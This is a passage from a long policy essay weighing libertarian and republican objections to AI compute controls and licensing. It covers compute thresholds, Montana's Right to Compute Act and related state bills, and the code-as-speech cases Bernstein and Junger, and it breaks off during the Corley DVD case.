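# Libertarian and Republican Objections to AI Compute Control and Licensing

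## Compute controls, licences and two meanings of freedom

Compute means the chips, data centres and processing time that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governments have begun to control it. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The European Union imposes legal duties on providers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Researchers have proposed going further, with licences for large training runs and chips that stop working once an allowance runs out.

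Critics say that compute controls and licences threaten freedom, by which they can mean two different things. Libertarians object to interference with people who build or run models. Republicans, in the political theorist's sense, object when those people are subject to power they do not control. The two complaints can sound identical but have different remedies. Libertarians want less control, while republicans may accept a good deal of it if somebody can hold the controllers to account.

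### Why governments reach for chips

A developer trains a model by running a learning procedure over a very large body of data. This produces a set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Engineers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The legal thresholds now under discussion are around 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP for one training run.

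*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through compute, based on four properties of compute. Large training runs are detectable, because they need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use enormous amounts of power. By one estimate the paper cites, only about 140 data centres of the size used to train the leading models existed in 2023. Chips are excludable, because whoever holds one can stop others from using it, and two people cannot use the same processing time at once. Chips are also easy to count and to rate by speed. Finally, very few firms make them. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines made only by the Dutch company ASML.

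The other ingredients of AI are harder to control than compute. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Trained weights are also hard to control, because a single copy of a model needs little hardware to run. Once the weights circulate, a regulator is unlikely to find every machine that runs them. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on the use of AI need support from rules on its development, and that compute is the most practical place to apply them.

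Training compute is only a rough proxy for danger, though. *Beyond Training* (2026) points to inference scaling, in which a developer gets more ability out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or sample many answers, sometimes at a cost close to that of a small training run. It concludes that training thresholds (amounts of computation above which a legal duty applies) remain useful as a first filter but are not enough on their own. Compute figures are also hard to check. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers' own reports, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Both weaknesses bear on freedom. A threshold that tracks danger badly will burden people who pose none, and the obvious fix, letting an official adjust it case by case, gives that official more power.

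### Six tools

"Compute control" covers at least six tools, and they differ in what a developer may still do without anyone's consent.

Notification is the lightest control, requiring a developer to give the government certain information but letting it then carry on. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, and to share the results of their safety tests. Another order revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but does not need permission to begin training.

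In an audit, an outsider inspects records, hardware or the model itself to check whether the developer's account is true. Cloud companies already keep billing data on chip-hours, networking and power that auditors could use, and Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals of this kind. Those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who disguise their work. An audit takes up the developer's time and reduces its privacy. It doesn't stop any activity by itself, but its findings may give another authority grounds to act.

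Under a licensing rule, training a model, releasing it or exporting a chip is unlawful until an official approves it, whereas a notification rule lets a developer proceed unless someone intervenes. Proposals for frontier AI would require a licence to obtain a large amount of compute, or to use it for specified purposes. Sastry and colleagues record the main objections: licensing can keep out competitors, centralise power, and invite regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry comes to steer its own regulator.

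Export controls restrict the sale of goods across a border. The US rules of October 2022, revised a year later, prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI. The rules defined those chips by performance and made exceptions for consumer hardware such as gaming chips. An export control may be a flat ban or a licensing system, so officials may have more discretion under one export control than under another.

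All four of these tools depend on people being able to disobey and face the consequences. Controls built into chips would remove much of that ability. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of tiny security blocks are spread across the chip, each holding a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. A cheaper option would adapt the performance counters already in H100s, but these were built for debugging and can be accessed by firmware, so Ansari rates this option the weakest against a determined cheat. None of these controls is close to general use. One estimate in his survey is that development would take 18 months to four years,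 and that it would take another four years to get enough of the chips into service.

A pure cap on computation sets a limit that nobody may exceed, while a licensing rule lets a developer apply for permission to build a very large model. Both are easily confused with chip controls because proposals often combine them. One scheme in Ansari's survey, for example, would have chips halt automatically after a preset number of operations. But a legislature could set a cap by statute without using chip controls, and chips could also enforce a licence. A threshold of 10^26 operations could therefore trigger a duty to notify the government, a licence requirement, or a ban.

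### Freedom as non-interference

The best-known statement of the idea of freedom that libertarians rely on is *Two Concepts of Liberty*, an Oxford lecture by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1958). Berlin called people free to the degree that no other human being interferes with their activity, and he named this negative liberty.

For Berlin, an obstacle reduces negative liberty only if it comes from other people. Someone who cannot jump ten feet in the air lacks an ability, and Berlin thought it eccentric to call that coercion. He argued that a man too poor to buy a loaf of bread counts as unfree only for those who believe that other people's arrangements keep him poor. Similarly, a start-up that cannot afford ten thousand chips loses negative liberty only if one believes that other people's arrangements keep it short of money, whereas a law forbidding it to rent chips it can afford clearly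 reduces its negative liberty.

Berlin also saw that freedom in this sense is "principally concerned with the area of control, not with its source". A liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects more of it than an interventionist democracy would. For anyone who measures freedom by the absence of interference, an elected parliament and a minister acting on a whim reduce it equally if they forbid the same training run.

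A policy can interfere with liberty and still be justified. Berlin treated non-interference as one good among several, quoting the line "Freedom for the pike is death for the minnows". He pointed out that the classical English writers accepted legal limits on action for the sake of justice, security or freedom itself. Such liberals can agree that a licence restricts liberty and still vote for it if the danger is great enough. Libertarians, in today's sense of the word, start from the same idea of freedom but give it far more weight, so they think the state needs an unusually strong reason to interfere at all. (Berlin applied "libertarian" more loosely, to Locke and Mill among others.) State right-to-compute laws in the US put a presumption of this kind into statute.

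### Freedom as non-domination

Republican theory belongs to a tradition that looks back to ancient Rome and includes Machiavelli, the English republicans of the seventeenth century and American founders such as Madison. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit have led its modern revival. The theory is unrelated to the US Republican Party, so a Republican legislator can defend a right-to-compute law on purely libertarian grounds, and a Democrat can raise the republican objection against a federal agency.

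Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, builds the theory from single choices. One agent interferes in another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (typically the same act with a penalty attached), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A person is dominated in a choice whenever somebody else has the power to interfere more or less at will, even if that power is never used. Republicans call such power arbitrary, meaning roughly that nothing and nobody sufficiently controls it. Pettit's modern example is a worker who has latitude but lacks liberty, because the employer lets the worker speak out about the government at election time but could fire the worker for it.

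Pettit considers domination most serious when it affects the basic liberties. These are choices that are important for a flourishing life, that all citizens can exercise together, and that the law should secure for them equally. His examples include communicating with others, moving house and making contracts. Training a large model is not among them, although he adds that the list of basic liberties changes with technology and culture.

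The example republicans use most often is the slave with a kind master. The law allows the master to do almost anything to his slaves, but he happens to leave them alone. If freedom is the absence of interference, these slaves have a good measure of it, and more than the slaves of a cruel master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry adds the example of a slave who becomes skilled at reading his master's moods and so avoids trouble more and more often. On the non-interference view, his freedom grows as he gets better at pleasing the man who owns him. Republicans find this absurd, because the master still has just as much power over him, even though the slave's life is more comfortable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) puts the requirement for freedom in terms of possible worlds. People need protection in the worlds where others would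 very much like to interfere, as well as in the actual one, where they do not bother.

Interference can also occur without domination, which Pettit illustrates with an alcohol cupboard. Andrea wants to drink less, so she gives Bob the key and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. That evening she asks for it and he refuses. Bob has interfered by removing her option of a drink that night. But she is not under his arbitrary power, because he holds the key on her terms, has to answer to her for how he uses it, and must return it the next day if she still wants it. If Bob could change the terms as he liked or keep the key for good, the same refusal would be an act of domination.

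An agency that has an unchecked legal power to shut down any data centre, but has never used it, resembles the kind master. A regulator that refuses a training run under rules that developers and other citizens control would resemble Bob. It is much harder to say whether any real regulator does, because Andrea wrote her own instructions, whereas no citizen writes the law alone. Goldwater also disputes the examples, arguing that each, properly described, is a case of greater or lesser interference.

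### Four facts to establish

Anyone judging a proposed control needs to know what it forbids, who makes decisions under it, what criteria they use, and who can overturn their decisions. These details are rarely clear from the policy's name.

To measure how much a proposal interferes, one mostly needs to know which act it forbids and at what threshold. A notification rule forbids training above the threshold without giving notice, a licensing rule forbids it without approval, and a cap forbids it altogether. The threshold matters as much as the type of rule, since a threshold of 10^26 operations affects a handful of large companies, while a much lower one would affect universities and small firms.

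The remaining facts matter chiefly to the republican. The decision may be made by a legislature that sets a number in a statute, an agency that grants or refuses applications, or, where chips check for a valid digital licence before they run, whoever issues those licences. Criteria can be as definite as a FLOP count or as loose as "the public interest", and even a definite number may change. The EU's AI Act allows its threshold to be updated but, as Ansari notes, has no automatic formula for doing so. The republican also asks whether an affected developer, user or member of the public can take a decision to a court or another independent body with the power to reverse it. Executive Order 14110 shows why it matters who can overturn a decision. One president imposed its reporting duties by signature, and another removed them the same way fifteen months later.

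## Testing for interference: the right to compute

A licensing rule for large training runs interferes with developers because it removes the option of training without approval. Laws against theft interfere with people too, so libertarians need a standard for which interference a government may impose. They have drawn on three. The strictest treats property rights as limits that no public benefit can override. A looser one presumes liberty but lets the state prevent harm to other people. The most modest requires the government to justify its restrictions with evidence. Montana enacted a version of the modest standard in 2025, and legislators in several other states have tried to copy it.

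### Property rights and the problem of risk

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the most uncompromising version in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On the usual reading, he holds that people own themselves and whatever they have justly acquired, for instance by voluntary exchange. Their rights are side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good. A government that aimed only to minimise rights violations might violate one person's rights to prevent five violations elsewhere, but side constraints forbid this.

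A developer who buys chips from a willing seller, hires willing engineers and trains a model in her own building touches nobody else's body or property. On the libertarian view, an official who forbids the training run takes away her decision about how to use what she owns, and a benefit to millions of other people does not justify this. A licence is hardly better on this view, because she then needs the official's consent to switch on her own machines.

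Nozick's theory still allows a good deal of law. He thought the state should protect people against force, theft and fraud, and enforce contracts. He also held that owning something, such as a knife, doesn't entitle the owner to injure others with it. A developer who lies to customers about what a model can do commits fraud, and one whose model wrecks a hospital's records owes the hospital damages.

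Acts that might harm somebody but probably won't are harder to judge, and Nozick devoted much of a chapter to them. If any chance of violating someone's rights were itself a violation, nobody could drive a car. But if the chance didn't matter until harm occurred, playing Russian roulette on a stranger would be wrong only if the gun fired. The obvious solution is to set a probability of harm above which an act becomes impermissible, but Nozick doubted that a theory of natural rights had any principled way to choose it.

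Nozick set out three ways of treating a risky act. A community can prohibit the act and punish it even when nobody gets hurt, permit it provided the actor compensates anyone actually harmed, or permit it only if the actor compensates everyone exposed to the risk. The second option restricts people least, but Nozick saw reasons to go beyond it. People who know that others are allowed to injure them and then pay compensation will live in fear, including the many who are never injured and so receive nothing. In addition, no payment can make up for some injuries, especially death.

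Both reasons apply to the worst harms that compute controls are meant to prevent. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, its developer could not compensate the dead and could not come close to affording compensation for the survivors. Nozick considered people in this position, who have neither the funds nor the insurance to cover the damage they might do. He thought others could forbid them to act but might have to compensate them for the disadvantage this caused. His example was an epileptic forbidden to drive. Almost everyone drives, so the people who gain in safety owe the epileptic something, perhaps his taxi fares. They would owe nothing to someone they stopped from playing Russian roulette on others or using an unusually dangerous manufacturing process, because most people don't normally do these things.

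A training run of 10^26 operations looks more like the manufacturing process than like driving. But one could also describe it as using a computer, which nearly everybody does. Nozick conceded that his principle depends heavily on how one classifies an act, and he had no settled method for classifying acts. The right-to-compute laws adopt the broad description, which covers both a laptop and a data centre.

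Releasing model weights raises a separate problem, because the harm would usually depend on what somebody else did with them. In a passage on pre-emptive attack, Nozick considered the rule that nobody may prohibit an act that can cause harm only if someone later makes a major decision to do wrong. He noted that the rule would protect a person who published the plans of bank alarm systems. It would seem to protect the release of weights too, though it would not protect a developer whose model might do serious damage without any human deciding to do wrong.

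Nozick's argument is therefore strong against a ban on computing that endangers nobody, and much weaker against control of dangerous training runs. His followers can accept liability and fraud law, probably compulsory insurance, and perhaps a ban on runs that threaten third parties. They would still object to requiring every large developer to get a licence when only some pose a danger, though the strength of that objection depends on whether anyone can identify the dangerous runs in advance. In a footnote, Nozick left open whether side constraints hold when respecting them would lead to moral catastrophe.

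### Harm to others

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended a presumption of liberty without appealing to natural rights or any other abstract right. He based it on utility, which he understood broadly as people's permanent interests. His harm principle allows society to exercise power over an adult against that person's will only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own good.

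Mill thought the state could act before harm happened. He held that a "definite risk of damage" to an individual or to the public makes a matter one for morality or law rather than liberty. Society must still judge whether interfering would do more good than harm. So the harm principle cannot settle the argument about AI licensing by itself. The two sides mostly agree that the state may prevent mass casualties, but they disagree about whether large training runs create a definite risk of them.

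Mill's discussion of poisons comes closest to compute control. Poisons have innocent uses as well as murderous ones, and a restriction affects both. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because this would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to obtain for legitimate purposes. He preferred a register in which the seller recorded the buyer's name and address, the time, the quantity and the stated purpose. In AI policy terms, he rejected licensing in favour of a notification rule. He also warned that governments can abuse the power to prevent crime more easily than the power to punish it, because officials can claim that almost any freedom makes some crime easier.

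But Mill's preference for the register depended on facts about poison. He said a ban on making and selling poisons would be right if people bought them only to commit murder. A doctor's certificate would have burdened many ordinary buyers, whereas a licence required at 10^26 operations would burden a handful of large companies. One bad decision by such a company might also hurt far more people than a bottle of arsenic could. Someone who reasons as Mill did could therefore oppose the certificate and support the licence.

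Libertarians who cite Mill on behalf of AI companies also have to deal with his view that trade is a social act. He held that selling goods affects other people's interests, so society may in principle regulate it. A company that sells access to its model is trading. Mill supported free trade because he thought it produced cheap, good-quality products, and he distinguished this argument from the one for individual liberty. He did think that trade restrictions intended to make a product hard to obtain violated liberty, but he meant the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. A researcher who wants to buy chips therefore has a stronger complaint under his argument than the company that wants to sell them.

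### The burden of proof

Neither the argument from property nor the argument from harm can settle whether to restrict a model when nobody knows how dangerous it will be. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof, because that side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill placed the burden on those who favour a restriction. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state legislators, takes the same position on computing. Its policy director, Morabito, argued in *Jake Morabito Testimony in New Hampshire* that a right to compute shifts the burden from the citizen to the government, but denied that it gives anyone a "blank check" for harmful conduct.

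Strict scrutiny is a demanding version of this rule in US constitutional law. It requires the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. A restriction usually fails if a less burdensome one would achieve the same purpose. Courts reserve strict scrutiny for a few kinds of law, including those that burden fundamental rights and some that restrict speech. They judge most business regulation by the rational-basis test, which requires the challenger to show that the law has no reasonable connection to any legitimate purpose.

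The choice of test can decide a case. Suppose a state restricts large training runs while experts are evenly divided on whether they are dangerous. The state would almost certainly win under the rational-basis test, since a reasonable legislator could side with the worried experts, but it would probably lose under strict scrutiny. Right-to-compute laws are meant to make courts apply strict scrutiny to the regulation of computers instead of the more lenient rational-basis test.

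### Montana's statute, clause by clause

Montana was the first state to enact a right-to-compute law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The bill passed the Senate 50–0 and the House 61–38, with only three House Democrats in favour, and the governor signed it on 16 April 2025 (Olness and Dietrich, *Senate Bill 212*, 2025).

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) opens with a finding that the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression "also embody" a fundamental right to own and use technological tools, including computational resources. Under its main clause, government actions that restrict people's ability to privately own or use these resources "for lawful purposes" must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is close to the wording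 of strict scrutiny, and "demonstrably" suggests that the government has to produce evidence.

The phrase "lawful purposes" in the main clause could be disputed in court. If a new rule made it unlawful to train a model without a licence, the state might argue that the act didn't protect unlicensed training because it had no lawful purpose. On that reading the act would protect almost nothing, since the state could remove protection from any activity by banning it. A court would more likely consider the purpose apart from the disputed rule. A developer who trains a model to design medicines has a lawful purpose whether or not she needs a licence.

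The other phrase, which comes straight after it, describes a restriction on computing as one "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". This may be a comment on all such restrictions, or it may add a condition that a challenger must first prove an infringement of property or speech rights. The first, broader reading fits the legislature's finding better, because the finding applies the same test to "any restrictions" without this condition. A city defending its rules would argue for the narrower reading.

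The act defines its terms broadly. Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms, networks, machine learning and any other tool, digital or analogue, that helps people to process or use information. Government actions include "any law, ordinance, regulation, rule, policy, condition, test, permit, or administrative practice" that restricts the common or intended use of such a resource by its owner or the owner's "invitees". Because the list includes permits, a state licence for training would have to pass the test. It is less clear whether a company that rents chips from a cloud provider counts as an invitee, a property-law term for someone who enters premises at the owner's invitation. The main clause helps the renter's case because it protects people who "make use of" computing resources as well as those who own them.

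A compelling government interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The act gives four examples:

- ensuring that operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI have a risk-management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
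- preventing or stopping common-law nuisances caused by data-centre buildings and equipment

The list is open, because the act introduces it with the words "includes but is not limited to". None of the examples mentions dangerous model capabilities, but a court could add them. The recitals would help the state because they acknowledge that technology industry leaders have warned of high risks to public health and safety from some applications of powerful computing.

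The act applies to state and local government. It does not affect federal law, and a state could not override valid federal law anyway. The act therefore does not protect a chip exporter in Montana from federal export controls, and it would not protect a developer from a federal licensing requirement for training.

The act also imposes one duty on private parties. An organisation that uses an AI system to make consequential decisions in controlling critical infrastructure must develop a reasonable risk-management policy after deploying the system. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The organisation need not submit the policy for approval, and the act sets no penalty for failing to write one.

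Some accounts say the act requires more than it does. The Mackinac Center (2026), a free-market research institute in Michigan, wrote that Montana requires an annual risk review and a shutdown mechanism that allows humans to regain control. The enrolled text, the final version that both chambers passed, contains neither requirement. The phrase "shutdown capabilities" appears only in the bill's title on the closing page, next to the words that replaced it. A Senate committee amended the bill in February 2025, so the mistaken accounts probably describe an earlier draft.

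The Mackinac Center also quotes the act as requiring a compelling interest "in public health or safety", as does the Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act*. The enrolled clause does not contain this phrase either. The act's actual definition refers more generally to protecting the public, which gives the government more room to justify a restriction.

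### The model act and the other states' bills

ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill for other legislatures, has the same test as Montana's law and almost the same definitions, but omits the duty to write a risk-management policy. ALEC probably adapted it from Montana's text. The model has nine sections, yet it refers four times to "sections 1 through 7" as the substance of the act, which fits Montana's numbering but not its own. It also lists infrastructure risk policies as a compelling interest, although it doesn't require anyone to have one.

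New Hampshire came closest to following Montana. House Bill 1124, the New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026), adds the state's constitutional right to privacy to the rights of property and expression. Under the bill, no government entity may restrict lawful computing "or otherwise infringe" a person's rights in computing resources unless the restriction passes the test. The words "or otherwise" make the restriction itself an infringement, which avoids the ambiguity in Montana's main clause. Like the model act, the bill contains no risk-management duty. A House committee approved it 15–0, and the House passed it by voice vote on 11 March 2026. The Senate sent it to interim study on 14 May, and Citizens Count's *Protect right to own and use computing resources* (2026) confirms that it did not become law.

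The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), House Bill 4657, follows Montana's law nearly word for word, including the risk-management duty. The House referred it to committee in January 2026, and LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657* (2026) showed no further action as of June. According to the South Carolina Association of Counties (2026), sponsors must refile any bill that did not pass by the end of the 2026 session, so this bill has almost certainly lapsed.

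The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, House Bill 392, differs more from Montana's law. It protects "use, development, deployment, or possession" of a computational resource, and the word "development" makes it easier to argue that training is covered. The bill expressly restricts permit requirements, and it applies to existing agency and local government rules as well as new ones. In one respect, its test is easier for the government to meet. Montana's definition treats an interest as compelling only if less restrictive means would not achieve it. In Ohio, the government need only show that it cannot achieve the interest without some burden on lawful computing, though that burden must still be narrowly tailored.

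Ohio's definition of "state agency" also excludes the General Assembly, the state's legislature. The bill would therefore stop a city or an agency from setting up a licensing scheme without strong grounds, but would not limit one that the legislature enacted. FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025) lists a favourable committee report, with amendments, on 10 June 2026. In August the Ohio House's *House Bill 392* page still showed no floor vote. The two-year session closes at the end of 2026, and a bill that has not passed by then must start again.

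### The first lawsuit

The Montana act appears to have reached court for the first time in November 2026, in a zoning dispute. The previous month, Missoula's city council had broadened its definition of a data centre and essentially prohibited data centres in the city, with exceptions for some small-scale uses. CubCloud AI, a local company with 18 employees, sued. It runs an 850-square-foot data centre in an industrial area near the airport and wants to add a separate building for more computers, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana* (2026). The Goldwater Institute, an Arizona legal organisation, represents the plaintiffs.

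KPAX's *Local Missoula AI company files lawsuit against the City of Missoula* reports that CubCloud currently complies with the ordinance. The company's complaint is that it can no longer expand. It contends that new facilities would cause no noise, smells or other nuisance. If a court accepts this, the city loses the listed interest that best fits its case. CubCloud's chief executive, Joshua Rhines, agreed in MTPR's *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (2026) that much larger data centres should be strictly regulated, but objected that the city had put his company in the same category. This is an argument about narrow tailoring, and it differs sharply from Nozick's position, under which the owner of a large data centre has the same property rights as the owner of a small one.

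The city replies that the act does not let data-centre companies "locate wherever they please". The court may have to decide whether a rule about where computers can be located restricts people's ability to own or use them. The act's definition of government actions includes ordinances and permits, which helps CubCloud. But the company can still own computers and use them at its present site. The local press reports from November mention no ruling.

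The act had already affected local policy. Kidston's *Missoula County accepts report in pursuit of data center regulations* reports that the county's lawyers advised that the act probably makes an outright local ban untenable, but county staff thought they could still use zoning to deal with noise, water use, backup power and location. Residents who want tighter rules have drafted more than 70 pages of zoning regulations with the act in mind. According to KPAX's *Missoula community members craft proposed data center zoning regulations*, they say their proposal is narrowly tailored because it regulates physical infrastructure and documented effects outside the site. KTVQ's *Yellowstone County commissioners make move to gain more control over data centers* reports that the commissioners asked state legislators to clarify that counties keep their traditional zoning and permitting powers.

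So far the act has discouraged blanket bans and pushed local governments towards rules aimed at specific harms, which Mill would have recognised as progress. But these disputes all concern noise, water, electricity and land, and nobody has yet used the act against a rule about training or releasing AI models.

### How a licence could survive

Suppose a Montana agency required a licence for training runs above 10^26 operations. The act would apply because the licence is a permit. The agency would argue that preventing mass casualties is an interest of the highest order, and the act's open list of such interests would allow a court to agree. A developer would answer that compulsory notification or insurance could protect the public while burdening her less. She could add that the threshold covers harmless runs and misses smaller models that become dangerous through inference scaling. The court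 would uphold the licence if the agency's evidence was good enough.

Some supporters of these laws want a firmer rule. In *right to compute explained*, the advocates Barkley and Chinault count it as an infringement if a start-up must clear a vague licensing process merely because its product uses advanced AI. A vague process might well fail Montana's test, but the act doesn't rule out licensing itself. Under strict scrutiny, a sufficiently important goal can justify a restriction, a kind of justification that Nozick's side constraints exclude.

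If a licensing scheme survived in court, the burden of proof would also shift back to developers. The government would have justified the scheme once, but each applicant would then have to satisfy the agency that her own run was safe enough. If the agency turned her down, she could argue that the refusal was itself a government action and had to pass the test separately. But the act defines government actions as measures "enacted" by a government entity, which fits a general rule better than a decision about one applicant. Morabito's claim that the government must justify new burdens "before they can take effect" is also too strong. Neither Montana's act nor New Hampshire's bill provides for advance review, and CubCloud had to sue after the ordinance had passed.

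The state legislature is freer still, because an ordinary statute cannot stop a later legislature from passing a conflicting one. This is true even though Montana's definition of a government entity includes "any branch" of state government. The finding that the constitution already contains a right to compute doesn't change this either, because the courts decide what the constitution means. In *Montana should be first to ban data centers* (Boldman, 2026), a state senator announced that her first bill request for the 2027 session was a statewide ban on large data centres. If it passed, an opponent would need to persuade a court that the ban violated the constitution itself.

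Only a constitutional amendment would reliably bind the legislature, and New Hampshire considered one, CACR 6, which provided that the right of individuals to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". As summarised in FastDemocracy's *relating to the right to compute* (2025), it made no exception for compelling interests, which brought it much closer to Nozick's position than anything Montana enacted. A House committee recommended against it 17–0, and the House rejected it in January 2026, two months before passing the weaker statutory bill.

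## Testing for interference with speech: code and model weights

The First Amendment to the US Constitution already binds every US legislature and forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Montana's act draws on this idea when it treats computing as partly a matter of free expression. Opponents of software licences argue that publishing code is speech because programmers write it for other people to read. On this view, requiring a licence first is a prior restraint, which means requiring official permission before speech instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. If the argument works for AI, a licence to release a model needs a far stronger defence than ordinary business regulation does.

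The main decisions on code come from federal appeals courts, known as circuits, each of which binds the lower federal courts in its region. These decisions concern encryption programs and DVDs, and none deals with model weights.

### Bernstein and the encryption licence

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, in two short programs and later in plain English instructions. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them, it replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need one to "export" any of the three. It later exempted the paper. Bernstein sued. In 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. Its rules counted posting code on the internet as an export if foreigners could reach it, but generally required no licence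 for the same code in a printed book.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges held the rules unconstitutional. The case concerned source code, the text that programmers write in a language such as C. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. Judge Betty Fletcher found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher replied that "one drop" of functionality could not cancel the protection that expression would otherwise have. Judge Nelson dissented, calling source code a building tool. He wrote that most people who obtain encryption code want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in discussing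 the code.

The decision no longer has legal force. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. According to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), the larger panel never ruled. Other courts have still cited the opinion widely, and it survives in Silicon Valley as the slogan "code is speech".

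### What condemned the licence

The slogan leaves out most of the holding. Fletcher objected to the licensing scheme because it applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. She stressed that the ruling was narrow. She said that much software is surely not expressive, and she left open whether object code is expressive.

Officials judged applications case by case, asking only whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. Rejected applicants could not go to court. They could appeal only within the department, which had to answer "within a reasonable time".

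The finding that Snuffle was expressive brought the licensing scheme under the law of prior restraint, and the scheme was unlawful because of the discretion it gave officials and the safeguards it lacked. Fletcher accepted that a scheme for licensing expression can survive if strict procedures limit the officials who run it. But Fletcher suggested in a footnote that unbounded discretion alone may make a scheme unlawful, even where applicants can go to court, because a judge would have no standard against which to check the officials' decision.

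Fletcher took these requirements from two Supreme Court cases. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Court required that any restraint last only for a short, specified time and that a court review it quickly. The censor also had to go to court to suppress the film and prove the case for doing so, though the justices have since disagreed over whether every licensing scheme must meet this last requirement. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Court struck down a city's licensing scheme for newspaper racks because the mayor could refuse a permit merely by saying that it was "not in the public interest". The Court held that a government may not give an official unlimited discretion to license a manner of speech, even one it could ban outright without regard to content.

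This rule is odd if the only concern is how much speech the government prevents. A ban on newspaper racks prevents more than a mayor who approves nearly every application, yet the ban may be lawful while the mayor's power is not. A newspaper can also challenge such a scheme without ever applying for a licence. The objection is to the power an official holds, even if the official has never used it, which is how republicans object to the kind master. The *Bernstein* opinion cites a 1996 report by the National Research Council in which software vendors said they were "at the mercy of the export control regulators" and so had good reason not to complain about them in public. Republicans expect this sort of behaviour from people in that position.

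A libertarian can support the rule too. *Lakewood* objects to open-ended licensing because it encourages people to censor themselves and makes it hard to detect officials who abuse their power. Both reasons concern likely or hidden interference. A republican would object to such licensing even if everyone were certain that the mayor would never refuse a license.

The rule also covers less than republican theory does, because it applies only to licences closely connected with expression, while a republican has no reason to limit the objection to speech. *Lakewood* treated a building-permit law differently, although officials could use one to punish a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant. Such a law gives officials only occasional chances to interfere with speech, so the newspaper has to wait until it can allege actual misuse. The complaint about discretion is republican in structure,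 but the courts justify it partly on grounds that libertarians share.

### Junger, Corley and what code does

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs fell under its export rules. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but he would need one for an electronic version if it contained the controlled software. Junger did not apply for a licence and challenged the rules as a whole.

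The trial judge ruled against Junger because he thought the code's function overshadowed its expression. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that courts should consider the code's function when deciding how far the government may regulate it. The court described the test as intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than strict scrutiny. The government must have an important interest and must show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will in fact reduce them. National security could be a weighty enough interest, but the record did not settle whether it was.

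The Sixth Circuit agreed with Junger on the principle but didn't decide whether the licence requirement was lawful. The government had just amended the export rules, so the court sent the case back to the trial judge. Its holding on source code still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, and judges elsewhere still cite the decision, for example in *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

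In November 1999 Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted an article about DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption from DVDs so that users can copy the films. He attached the program, and compared leaving it out to "printing a story about a picture and not printing the picture". Eight film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which prohibits trafficking in technology designed primarily to get around protections like this encryption. After a trial, a judge barred him from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to sites that offered it.

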